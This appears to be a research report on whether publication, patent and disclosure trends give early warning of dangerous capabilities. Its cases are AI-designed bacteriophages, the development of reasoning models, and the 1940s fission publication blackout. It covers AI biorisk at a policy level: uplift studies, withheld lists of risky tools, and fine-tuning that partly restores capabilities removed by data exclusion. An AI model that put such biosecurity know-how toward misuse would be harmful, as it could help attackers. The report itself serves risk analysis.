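The index does not name its 57 finalists. Manlangit and colleagues interpret this as a deliberate precaution, and they withheld the most sensitive of their own data for the same reason. A list of the 13 Red tools would spare an attacker from sorting through 1,131 tools. It would probably be most useful to an attacker who had enough training to run a tool but did not know which one to choose. An expert would already know many of the names.

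Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from checking the ratings or finding out whether the Red tools came from fast-growing clusters, which would be the most direct comparison with ETO's method. Manlangit and colleagues wanted to know how governments regulate the tools in the index, but had to assemble a substitute list of 53 protein engineering models from American and British institutions.

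Others have chosen to publish only part of their findings. Epoch AI published its database but removed the information on safeguards, which researchers with a legitimate interest can request. RAND intends to put summaries on a public website and reserve the detailed assessments for trusted governments. It could also notify the developers of Red tools privately, and give a dated copy of the ratings to an independent body so that someone could check them years later.

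ETO can publish its clusters with little risk because a cluster such as "protein structure prediction" is too broad to help an attacker, but it is also too broad to help a defender. A warning that names a tool and explains why it is dangerous is more useful to both.

### From editing phages to writing them

AI models that write virus genomes offer a way to measure how much advance warning a monitor might get. The published work concerns bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria but not people. Doctors hope to use them against antibiotic-resistant infections.

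*Bacteriophage Genetic Edition Using LSTM* (Ataee, Brochet and Peña-Reyes, 2022) presented an early generative model for modifying phage genomes. The model used LSTM, a design older than the transformer. Someone monitoring publications would therefore have learned the right goal from the paper, but not the method that later achieved it.

In *Transformer model generated bacteriophage genomes are compositionally distinct from natural sequences*, Ratcliff (2024) tested megaDNA, the first publicly available model for generating virus genomes. Standard software classified 58% of its genomes as viral, but a simple neural network identified 93% of the generated genomes as artificial while wrongly flagging only about 2% of natural ones. Ratcliff concluded that megaDNA did not yet produce realistic genomes.

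In 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released Evo 2, a larger successor to Evo. Its first genome designs existed only on a computer (McCarty, *AI-Designed Phages*). That September, *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) reported the first working phages with AI-written genomes. According to CAS, which indexes chemical research, the team made nearly 300 designs and obtained 16 viable viruses, a success rate of about 5%.

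The table shows how long before this announcement each step became public. The last column applies if the monitor waits for an annual July update with data up to the previous December, the schedule of CSET's 2026 forecast.

| Step | Published | Notice from publication | Notice after the July update |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM model for editing phages | July 2022 | 38 months | 26 months |
| Test of megaDNA | September 2024 | 12 months | 2 months |
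| Release of Evo 2 | 2025 | A few months | None (10 months late) |

A growth forecast would probably have given less notice than this, because the topic would first have had to reach CSET's minimum of 20 papers in a year.

Anyone who read each paper as it appeared could have known for three years that researchers wanted to do this, and for one year that someone was attempting it with a public model. But Ratcliff's results did not indicate that working phages were only twelve months away. The actual warning time was also shorter than the table suggests, because King and colleagues must have had viable phages before they wrote the paper.

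*Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* (Merchant, King and colleagues, 2025) used the original Evo to design working genes, a simpler task than designing a whole genome. An early version appeared as a preprint in December 2024, nine months before the phage preprint, but *Nature* did not publish the study until November 2025, two months after the phage preprint. A monitor who read only journals would therefore have had no advance notice from the gene study.

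The phages show that AI can help design a working virus, but not that it can design a dangerous one. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by the US National Academies, found that AI models had limited ability to predict how pathogens cause disease. CAS adds that for longer genomes, the number of designs researchers must make and test grows much faster than the cost of computing. If the event of concern is a new human pathogen, the lead time is still unknown.

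### Tools and data that stay private

To make their tools safer, the developers of Evo 2 and of the open version of ESM3, a protein model, left certain virus sequences out of the training data. This can make a tool look safer than it is. Chan and colleagues describe a study in which researchers gave Evo 2 further training on the missing kind of data and recovered a modest part of the lost ability. Leaving out data does not weaken the publication signal, since the papers still appear and a careful reader can see what the developers removed.

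Other developers restrict access to the tool itself. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Google DeepMind allows only selected researchers to use its protein design tool AlphaProteo. A monitor can still read about such a tool but cannot test it independently.

The signal is weakest when a company keeps both its data and its methods private. Teran gives the example of Isomorphic Labs, which announced large improvements in drug design in 2026 and attributed them to unpublished data and methods. Such tools may be harder to misuse because fewer people can access them, but outsiders also know less about what they can do. These tools may also be among the best, since companies are far more prominent among Epoch AI's 72 notable models than in the rest of the database.

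Most developers are still fairly open. Epoch AI found public code for running 58% of the models, public training data for 46% and downloadable weights for 23%. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that in August RAND recommended protecting biological tools and datasets. If developers follow this advice, they may become less open. Good protection could reduce misuse, but it could also deprive RAND's own observatory of evidence unless developers agree to share it privately.

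### General-purpose models

Even perfect monitoring of specialised tools might miss the larger danger. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Sandbrink (2023) argued that language models could let more people attempt an attack, while biological design tools could make an attack by experts more harmful. If most potential attackers lack expertise, the models that frontier labs sell to the public may pose a greater risk than anything in the index.

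Recent tests give this objection some support. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) concluded that general-purpose models had already raised the risk. In April 2026, SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 outscored every human expert on its written evaluations. The model's results on tasks that required it to act as an agent were strong but less conclusive. In another 2026 study, which Chan and colleagues review, beginners with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as beginners with only the internet.

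Laboratory work has proved harder to improve. Chan and colleagues also describe a randomised trial with 153 participants, in which access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve beginners' ability to complete laboratory tasks, although those with access made modestly more progress on the intermediate steps. Those models are more than a year old, and critics think such trials understate the risk. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but mainly because existing evaluations provided so little information.

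There are also reasons to keep watching the specialised tools. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* warns that some of them could advance the scientific frontier and make deadlier attacks possible. They also have far fewer protections. Epoch AI found documented safeguards for 95% of frontier language models but only 1.4% of the other models in its database. Computing power is a useful guide to the abilities of language models, but GovAI considers it an open question whether the same is true of biological tools. A regulator who watched only the largest models could therefore overlook a small but dangerous one.

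The two kinds of system are also becoming harder to separate. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier labs, focuses on agents that operate specialised tools. In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology research that it offers only to approved users. Teran says the model can connect to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources, and also reports that general coding agents have made the published code of biological tools easier to use.

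A specialised tool can become more dangerous even if nobody changes it or publishes a new paper about it. Suppose a university publishes a tool, and RAND rates it Amber partly because only a trained computational biologist can install and run it. If a frontier lab releases an agent two years later that can run the tool for a beginner, the rating will be out of date.

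## Reasoning models and the research that labs do not publish

Most biological design tools come from universities, which usually publish their methods, but frontier language models come from companies that now keep much of their research private. Reasoning models show how this secrecy affects early warning, because the main ideas were first published openly, a company then developed them in private, and another company later published a working recipe.

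A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. It may write thousands of words of reasoning, find a mistake and try another approach. This makes it much better at mathematics, science and programming, and hacking agents depend heavily on programming skill.

### The open precursors

In March 2022, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues posted *STaR*, which described an early method for training models to reason. They gave a language model with six billion parameters a few worked examples and had it write out its reasoning on many questions. They kept the reasoning that reached the right answer. When the model failed, they showed it the answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. They then trained the original model on everything they had kept, and repeated the cycle.

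On common-sense questions, this raised accuracy to 72.5%, compared with 60% for the same model trained to answer directly. A model 30 times larger did about as well. On school maths problems, accuracy rose from 5.8% to only 10.7%. An analyst could have seen that a model can learn from its own correct work, but the maths score gave little reason to expect expert-level mathematics two years later.

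In May 2023, OpenAI researchers published *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023), a paper on process supervision, in which people judge every step of a solution instead of only the final answer. The researchers collected about 800,000 of these judgements and used them to train a model to score solutions. A language model wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each competition maths problem, and the scoring model selected one. The selected solution was correct for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a scoring model trained on final answers alone.

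The researchers used the scores to choose between finished solutions. They did not use the scores to train the language model to reason better, though they mentioned this as an obvious next step. A careful reader could therefore have guessed what OpenAI would try next, but not whether it would work.

### From Q* to o1

The next clue came in November 2023, when Reuters reported that some OpenAI staff saw a project called Q* as a possible breakthrough. OpenAI acknowledged the project in an internal email after Reuters contacted the company, according to Fortune (2023). According to the part of the Reuters report carried by OODA Loop, the model needed vast computing resources and solved maths problems at the level of grade-school students, but Reuters could not verify this.

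The story's most alarming claim, that researchers had sent OpenAI's board a letter warning of a threat to humanity, was also its least certain. Reuters had not seen the letter, and The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"* notes that a source told The Verge the board had never received it.

The early press reports on Q* did not explain how the model had acquired its ability in maths, which mattered more than the ability itself. A sceptic could reasonably have dismissed the ability as nothing new, since OpenAI had announced in March 2023 that GPT-4 solved 92% of a standard set of grade-school maths problems. A more specific report came in July 2024, when Reuters wrote that Q* had a new code name, Strawberry, and that a source had compared it to STaR.

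OpenAI released o1-preview, the first version of its o1 reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. On a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, the full o1 model solved an average of 74% of the problems, while GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading general model, solved 12%. OpenAI said it trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training makes the successful ones more likely. It also showed that accuracy rose with more training and with longer reasoning. But it did not publish the algorithm, the data or the amount of computing power used, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

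OpenAI published its safety report on the same day. In it, OpenAI rated the model's risk of helping with biological and other weapons as medium, a rating it had not given any earlier model. Outsiders therefore learned of the increased danger on the day they could first use the model.

### DeepSeek's recipe

Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). One version of its model, R1-Zero, learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without any human examples of reasoning. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and a simple program gives each one a reward, mainly for being correct. The training signal for answer *i* is

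A_i = (r_i − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose one of four answers is correct and earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct answer gets a signal of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the steps in the correct answer more likely. If all four answers are wrong, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore works only if the model can already solve some of the problems.

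The capability of the starting model helps to explain why the idea had more effect in 2025 than in 2022. DeepSeek started from a model with 671 billion parameters, and reinforcement learning raised its score on the olympiad qualifying exam from 15.6% to 71%. A 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained in a similar way reached only 47%. To predict these results, someone who knew the training method would still have needed to know how capable the starting model was.

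DeepSeek had published the formula in *DeepSeekMath* in February 2024. It also tried process supervision, the approach in OpenAI's 2023 paper, which scores individual steps. But DeepSeek found it hard to define a step or judge it reliably, and the model could learn to exploit the scores. An analyst who had considered process supervision the most likely route would have identified the right goal but perhaps the wrong method.

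### How much notice each source gave

The table applies the lead-time formula to these sources, with the release of o1-preview as the event. The last column again assumes that a monitor waits for the annual July update.

| Source | Date | Notice from publication | Notice after the July update |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | March 2022 | 30 months | 14 months |
| Process supervision paper | May 2023 | 16 months | 2 months |
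| Press reports of Q* | November 2023 | 10 months | – |
| *DeepSeekMath* | February 2024 | 7 months | None (10 months late) |
| Press report of Strawberry | July 2024 | 2 months | – |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | January 2025 | None (4 months late) | None (22 months late) |

In 2022, a monitor could have known that models can improve by learning from their own reasoning. By mid-2023, it was clear that OpenAI was investing in mathematical reasoning, and by the end of that year, it was also clear that some of its staff were excited about the results. Outsiders could not have known how large the improvement was until September 2024, or how to reproduce it until January 2025.

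The notice is shorter if the event is the first working system inside OpenAI. If the press reports were right, an early version existed by November 2023, 20 months after STaR and six months after the process supervision paper. The July update containing that paper would have arrived eight months too late, and the press reports would have given no notice because they described a system that already existed.

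The table also makes the early papers look like clearer warnings than they were, because it starts from the ones that turned out to matter. An analyst in 2022 would have had to pick STaR out of thousands of papers on language models. Growth in research on reasoning could have helped, but it would not have separated papers on training a model to reason from the many on how to word a prompt.

### Who still publishes

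A few years ago, the main concern was that companies had too much influence over published AI research. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry author also rose, from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020.

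Industry still builds nearly all the leading models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 to companies alone and one to a university alone. But companies produced only 11.5% of the 2024 AI papers whose authors' employers were known. A count of papers therefore mostly measures the work of people who do not build the leading models. The gap between companies' share of models and their share of papers is not in itself evidence of secrecy, because there are far more universities than AI companies.

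The most influential papers give better evidence of a change. Stanford HAI found that companies working without partners from other sectors wrote 19 of the 100 most cited AI papers of 2022, but only six of the top 100 from 2024. Some of the drop may reflect more collaboration with other sectors, since Google contributed to seven of the 2024 papers. Citation counts for recent papers are also likely to change.

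Conference papers show a similar decline. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used a language model to examine 56,800 papers from five leading conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell. These conferences published ten times as many papers in 2024 as in 2014, so a lower share does not necessarily mean that companies published less. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that the share of papers with industry funding also fell after 2020, and suggests that companies are turning to quicker and cheaper ways of publishing. Some research that companies would once have published at conferences may therefore now appear in preprints or company blog posts.

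The AI papers that are still published have become more open. Coakley and colleagues found that 64% of experimental papers in 2024 shared their code and used open data, up from 11% in 2014. Since 2018, papers with industry authors have documented their methods at least as well as purely academic ones. Coakley and colleagues suggest that the work companies still submit may be essentially academic, or may no longer give them a competitive edge. An analyst who looked only at published papers would conclude that AI research was becoming more transparent, even if labs were publishing less of their most important work.

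### What model reports leave out

Developers also disclose less about the models they release. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI gave test results but withheld the model's size, training method, data and computing power, citing competition and safety. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not disclose the parameter count, training data size or training time for several of their most resource-intensive recent models. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without training code, and only four with open-source training code.

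This removes one of the best signals outsiders had before ChatGPT, the growth in parameter counts. In the latest data, reported counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but this is weak evidence that models have stopped growing, because the plateau is mainly due to frontier labs no longer reporting theirs.

Computing power is harder to hide. Stanford HAI uses estimates by Epoch AI, which are based on a company's hardware and how it was probably used, or on a comparison of a model's test scores with those of models whose computing power is known. These estimates continue to rise. They replace some of the information that labs no longer publish, but they depend on more assumptions than a published figure does, and forecasters cannot use an estimate based on test scores as advance warning of the abilities those tests measure.

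Model reports can also be late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, and Fortune (2025) found two weeks later that it still had no model card, the document that summarises a model's abilities and safety tests. Google said it had tested the model before release and would publish a report. OpenAI released Deep Research earlier that year and published its safety report weeks later.

Using the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose, Stanford HAI found that leading developers became less transparent in 2025 after improving the year before. According to Fudan University, the average score fell from 58 to 40. Many of the index's questions and some of the companies it covers changed between editions, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

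### Publication rules at Google DeepMind

Google published the transformer paper within weeks of first applying to patent the design. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, had made publication much harder. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the report drew on seven current and former scientists, who described stricter vetting meant to protect the company's competitive edge. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) adds that some papers had to wait six months and that researchers needed several approvals.

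For an analyst who reads each paper as it appears, a six-month embargo takes six months off the lead time. With annual data, the loss depends on when the paper was finished. A paper finished in February 2025 would appear in August and still enter the July 2026 forecast. One finished in August 2025 would appear in February 2026, miss that forecast, and first count in July 2027. If researchers finish papers evenly through the year, half of the embargoed papers would enter the forecast a year late and the rest would not be delayed.

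The embargo also gives researchers at other companies time to make the same advance. If they publish first, an analyst may still learn of the advance on time, but will not know that Google DeepMind had it months earlier.

### Patents and trade secrets

Patents reveal little about the research that labs do not publish. Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* (2026) gives the number of US applications that companies filed in 2025, based on counts by IFI Claims, a patent data company.

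| Company | US applications in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Samsung | 682 |
| Google | 671 |
| Microsoft | 585 |
| OpenAI | 27 |
| Anthropic | 7 |
| DeepSeek | 0 |
| xAI | 0 |

The companies' complete portfolios are also small. PatentVest's *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026) counts 69 OpenAI patent families (groups of filings for one invention). OpenAI filed 49 of them itself and acquired the rest with two start-ups. Anthropic owns about 17 and filed only about one itself. PatentVest sells patent analysis, but the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, also finds that OpenAI's portfolio is small. WIPO's *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity* counts 35 OpenAI filings as of late 2025, mostly for product features such as image generation and text editing.

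Companies have several reasons to keep a training method secret instead of patenting it. A patent application must describe the invention, which would help rivals in countries where the patent does not apply. Training takes place inside a company's own data centres, so a patent owner would struggle to prove that a rival had copied the method. A patent also takes about two years to obtain, by which time the method may be out of date. Patents suit product features better, because rivals can see and copy a feature, and the owner can see that they have copied it.

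OpenAI holds some patents on training. PatentVest states that none covers a training recipe, but its own table lists six under training, scaling and safety. *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024), a post on the intellectual property law blog IPKat, argued that OpenAI was clearly not relying on trade secrets alone. It also noted that the patents describe the models and their training only broadly. An analyst would therefore not have learned from them how OpenAI trained o1.

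An OpenAI paper gave about a year and a half more notice of Operator, the company's agent that uses a web browser, than a patent did. In June 2022, OpenAI researchers published a way of teaching a model to play Minecraft from videos. In April 2023, OpenAI applied to patent essentially the same training method for teaching a model to use a keyboard and mouse. The patent became public in early 2024, about a year before OpenAI released Operator.

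Product patents usually become public too late to help with forecasting. PatentVest found that four patents on OpenAI's video generator, Sora, date from the day before the company announced it. An application filed that day would normally become public about 18 months after the announcement.

Meanwhile, total patent counts have risen quickly for other reasons. WIPO reports that published patent families in generative AI doubled from 18,862 in 2024 to 37,808 in 2025. SoftBank filed nearly 3,000 patent families in 2023, and almost all of them were published in 2025, enough to account for about 16% of that increase. The counts were also slow to reflect which technology mattered. In 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, there were 881 new patent families on large language models and 2,370 on generative adversarial networks, an older technology for generating images. By 2025, language models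 had more than 14,100 and generative adversarial networks had 5,245.

### Missing, late and misleading papers

Secrecy affects a growth forecast in three ways. The first is that unpublished papers lower recall. Suppose a topic has 100 papers a year, 20 of them from frontier labs, and the actual amount of research grows by 12% a year. Since the total number of papers in all fields grows by about 2% a year, the topic's share should rise by almost 10% a year, enough to count as extreme growth. If the labs stop publishing, only the other 80 papers a year remain visible, and that number reaches about 112 after three years. The topic then appears to have grown from 100 papers a year to 112, which raises its share by only about 2% a year, so the method issues no warning.

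Papers that appear late may still provide the right warning, but with less time to act on it. If a topic seems quiet because its best papers are under embargo, the publication count will eventually recover, but at the time an analyst cannot distinguish the delay from an absence of research.

Papers about minor work are harder to correct for because they look like evidence. The large, fast-growing AI clusters that ETO selects in the Map of Science include research on diagnosing plant diseases, monitoring lithium-ion batteries and teaching schoolchildren about AI. Their growth is real, but if frontier labs publish less about how they train models, such applications will make up a larger part of the map, and an analyst who looks for danger in the fastest-growing clusters will spend more time on them.

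### Results from unreleased models

Companies publish some of what their private systems achieve. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write programs and repeatedly improve them. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that the system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method needs. Google DeepMind also said that Google had been using one of the system's programs to schedule work in its data centres for over a year. In July, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI did not plan to release a model with that ability for several months.

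In both cases, outsiders learned that an AI system could do such work only after one had done it, so the lead time was negative, by more than a year for the scheduling program. A count of papers would also not have shown how important these results were. The AlphaEvolve paper adds one to the total for its topic, and would have done so even if the system had solved only easy problems. OpenAI announced its olympiad result without a research paper.

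### Machine-written papers

AI is making it easier for researchers outside the frontier labs to publish more, even as the labs publish less. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* that by September 2024 authors had used a language model to write or edit up to 22% of computer science papers. Much of this use is harmless editing, but Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Scientific production in the era of large language models* that arXiv authors posted about a third more papers after they began using these models.

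Software can also produce entire papers. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that proposes an idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper for about $15. The papers had many faults, but growth counts don't measure quality. At that price, the 20 papers a year that a cluster needs for a CSET forecast would cost about $300. A company that wanted to promote a technology, or a government that wanted to distract foreign analysts, could easily afford to make a topic look active.

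Using a topic's share of all papers solves part of the problem. If AI raises output equally in every topic, the shares do not change. If it adds a fraction x to all papers and y to the papers on one topic, that topic's share changes by a factor of

(1 + y) / (1 + x)

Extreme growth requires a topic to grow by a factor of 1.26 relative to the whole literature over three years. If machine-written papers add 10% to the whole literature, a topic with no other growth will meet the threshold once they add 39% to its own papers. This is most likely in topics where experiments run entirely on a computer, which include most of AI. The sixfold growth of arXiv's AI category in two years suggests that differences in growth between subjects may already be large.

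A flood of new papers also distorts other indicators. The original growth formula depends mostly on how recent a cluster's papers are, so the flood makes any cluster look young. Analysts could give more weight to cited papers, but they would have to wait for citations, and machine-written papers can cite each other. Counting active research groups instead of papers would probably be more robust, because a credible laboratory is harder to invent than a paper.

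### What open developers and followers restore

The best counterargument is that research rarely stays secret for long. DeepSeek posted its R1 paper 132 days after the release of o1-preview, and Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, posted a paper on training its own reasoning model the same day. Mark Chen, then OpenAI's chief research officer, said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. Together, the two papers gave monitors most of what OpenAI had withheld about the method.

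The delay is longer if measured from when the capability first existed. If the reports about Q* were right, OpenAI had an early version of the capability at least 14 months before the R1 paper. Followers also tend to reveal methods only after a leader has shown that they are worth copying. DeepSeek had published its training formula before o1, but the formula attracted far more attention after R1 matched OpenAI's results.

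When developers release a model's weights, outsiders can test what it can do instead of relying on a paper alone. DeepSeek released the weights of R1, but not its training data or training code. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, also releases the data and code for its OLMo models. Stanford HAI reports that one of these, with nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4, achieved comparable results on several tests through careful selection of its training data. Such results show outsiders what is possible with open methods, but not what the same methods would produce with a frontier lab's computing power.

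A delay of a few months may not matter much if the danger depends on wide access. When the main threat is criminals running an open-weight model without safeguards, defenders get the paper and the model on the same day as the criminals, and the earlier closed model has already given some warning. But if the danger comes from the strongest model, such as an intrusion that only a frontier lab's system could carry out, the open version arrives after the event.

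This reply also depends on open developers staying open. OpenAI and Google were once open too. Open developers publish partly to attract researchers and customers, but they have more to lose by sharing their methods if they take the lead.

### What system cards and disclosure laws restore

System cards, the safety reports that OpenAI and Anthropic publish, restore information about capabilities but reveal little about methods. A good system card is more useful than papers on training for finding out whether a model can hack a network. But the card usually comes out with the model, so its lead time for the capability is zero at best, and the company chooses most of the tests.

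California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required some of this disclosure since January 2026. It applies to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest rules apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework and, before or when they release a new frontier model, a report that includes a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. Releasing a model before its model card, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, could now break the law. Companies may still leave out trade secrets, so the law does not make them resume publishing their training methods.

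SB 53 also covers models that a company has not released. The largest developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. This is one of the few rules that could give notice of a capability before the public can use it. But the summaries are confidential, and less than three months passed between the release of GPT-5.6 Sol and the announcement of GPT-6 Astra.

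The European Union's AI Act requires earlier notice. A developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has used, or will use, more than 10^25 computing operations in training. This notice can come before training ends, and it gives officials an indication of scale that anyone could once get from parameter counts. Under the EU's code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, developers also send the Commission's AI Office a detailed report on the model's risks and safeguards by the time they put the model on the European market, though the public may see only a summary.

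Officials in Brussels and Sacramento can therefore learn more than the open literature shows, and sometimes earlier. Analysts outside government get much less from these laws. If a company trains a model and uses it only internally, the public might learn nothing about it until the company announces a result or an employee speaks to a journalist.

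## The end of open publication on nuclear fission, 1940 to 1942

When an organisation stops publishing, outsiders lose information about its research, but the missing papers can also be a clue. In the best-known example, a Soviet physicist noticed in 1942 that American journals no longer contained new papers on nuclear physics and correctly concluded that the United States had a secret programme.

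### From open papers to censorship

In December 1938, scientists in Germany discovered that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus, which physicists named fission. If each split released two or more neutrons, these could split other nuclei and start a chain reaction, which might power a reactor or a bomb. Physicists in several countries immediately began studying this possibility. By April 1939, teams in New York and Paris had found that fission releases neutrons and estimated how many.

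Weart's *Scientists with a secret* traces the attempt to keep such results out of print. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, had worried about chain reactions since 1933 and feared that Nazi Germany would build a bomb. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, first answered the idea of secrecy with "Nuts!", but in March 1939 he agreed to delay the New York papers. Szilard and his friends then proposed that physicists keep sending papers to journals, which would record who had been first but postpone printing. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately.

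Leading British physicists supported the plan to withhold fission results, but Frédéric Joliot, the head of the Paris team, refused. He disliked secrecy, doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement and feared losing research money if rivals published first. On 22 April 1939 his team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The paper prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and official research programmes followed. The warning therefore came from specialists who understood one published paper, and a count of papers would have added little.

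After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. Most American scientists kept publishing until the following summer, but a few important results were withheld. One was Fermi's measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and so was suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested withholding it, and kept it secret only after George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia, asked him to. German scientists later got the same measurement wrong and relied on deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Szilard had more success with Louis Turner of Princeton, who held back a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new fissionable element. The element was plutonium, which turned out to offer the easiest route to a bomb.

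In June 1940 the *Physical Review* published a paper on the first step towards plutonium. The two Berkeley physicists who wrote it had not seen the connection with fission, and other scientists protested. By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was organising a committee to check papers before publication. (Weart dates his proposal to about the beginning of June, while Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American history, dates it to April.) Journal editors agreed to send the committee their papers on fission. It approved the harmless ones and held back the rest, which Breit expected to publish later with their original dates. Within weeks the committee controlled American publication on fission, although the government took no part.

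### Flerov's letter

In 1940, Georgy Flerov helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being hit by a neutron. After Germany invaded in June 1941, Soviet nuclear research stopped because most physicists moved to war work. Flerov wanted to restart it but could not convince his colleagues or officials. According to a review of the historian David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books, Flerov became more determined when he found no new papers on nuclear physics in American journals. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

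| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1940 | American physicists begin to censor papers on fission |
| Late summer 1941 | Britain decides to build a bomb |
| October 1941 | President Roosevelt approves further American work on a bomb |
| April 1942 | Flerov writes to Stalin |
| September 1942 | Stalin orders a study of whether a uranium bomb is possible |
| July 1945 | The United States tests the first atomic bomb |

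Flerov's warning came 39 months before the first test, a long lead time compared with the other cases. It also came 22 months after the papers began to disappear, but an earlier warning could have been wrong. In the summer of 1940, 16 months before Roosevelt's decision, the United States had only a nearly inactive government committee on uranium, and American physicists were censoring themselves because they feared what Germany might learn.

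Published papers had already prompted a Soviet warning 14 months before Flerov's letter. In February 1941, Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, pointed out that recent research, most of it foreign, implied that a chain reaction was possible in uranium. Maslov's letter explained the physics, whereas a reader could infer from the silence in the journals only that somebody was hiding something.

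Soviet spies had also given a more specific warning. In September 1941, seven months before Flerov's letter, a spy in London confirmed that Britain had decided to build a bomb, according to a summary of Holloway's work by Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). The next month a secret British report reached Moscow. It estimated that a bomb would need about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium and proposed a way to produce it, as Holloway explains in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018). Moscow did nothing with the report at first, partly because the German army was approaching the city.

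Historians give espionage more weight than the letter. According to the New York Review of Books, it is unclear whether the letter alone would have made a difference. Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb geographies* attributes the Kremlin's interest to intelligence reports, while the Wilson Center credits both those reports and Stalin's own scientists. Even if the letter influenced Stalin, it could not have helped his scientists much with the design. Kurchatov, the physicist in charge of the Soviet project, learned from the British report that a bomb was much more feasible than he had thought, and spies later supplied a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb.

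### Silence in Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a secret programme exists once an analyst has noticed the silence. Let *p* be the chance of a programme before anyone checks the journals, *a* the chance of silence if there is a programme, and *b* the chance of silence if there is not. After silence, the chance of a programme is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose that *p* is 10% and *a* is 90%. The result then depends on *b*.

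| Chance of silence without a programme (*b*) | Chance of a programme after silence |
|---|---|
| 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 90% | 10% |

Silence is strong evidence of a secret programme if it is rare without one, but it is no evidence if it is equally common with or without one. The chance of silence with a programme, *a*, matters much less here. Lowering *a* from 90% to 60% in the first row reduces the result only from 91% to 87%.

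Flerov had good reason to think *b* was low. Fission had been one of the most active subjects in physics, and researchers at several universities had been racing to publish. Not publishing also put researchers at a disadvantage, especially young ones. Szilard thought physicists who had not yet made their names should receive extra pay if they gave up publishing.

But *b* was not negligible, because the United States had been at war since December 1941 and American physicists might have moved to other war work, as Soviet physicists had. An analyst could have tested this explanation by checking whether the number of papers in other branches of physics had fallen as much. That check would not have ruled out the possibility that physicists were keeping quiet about fission even though nobody had decided to build a bomb, as they had in 1940.

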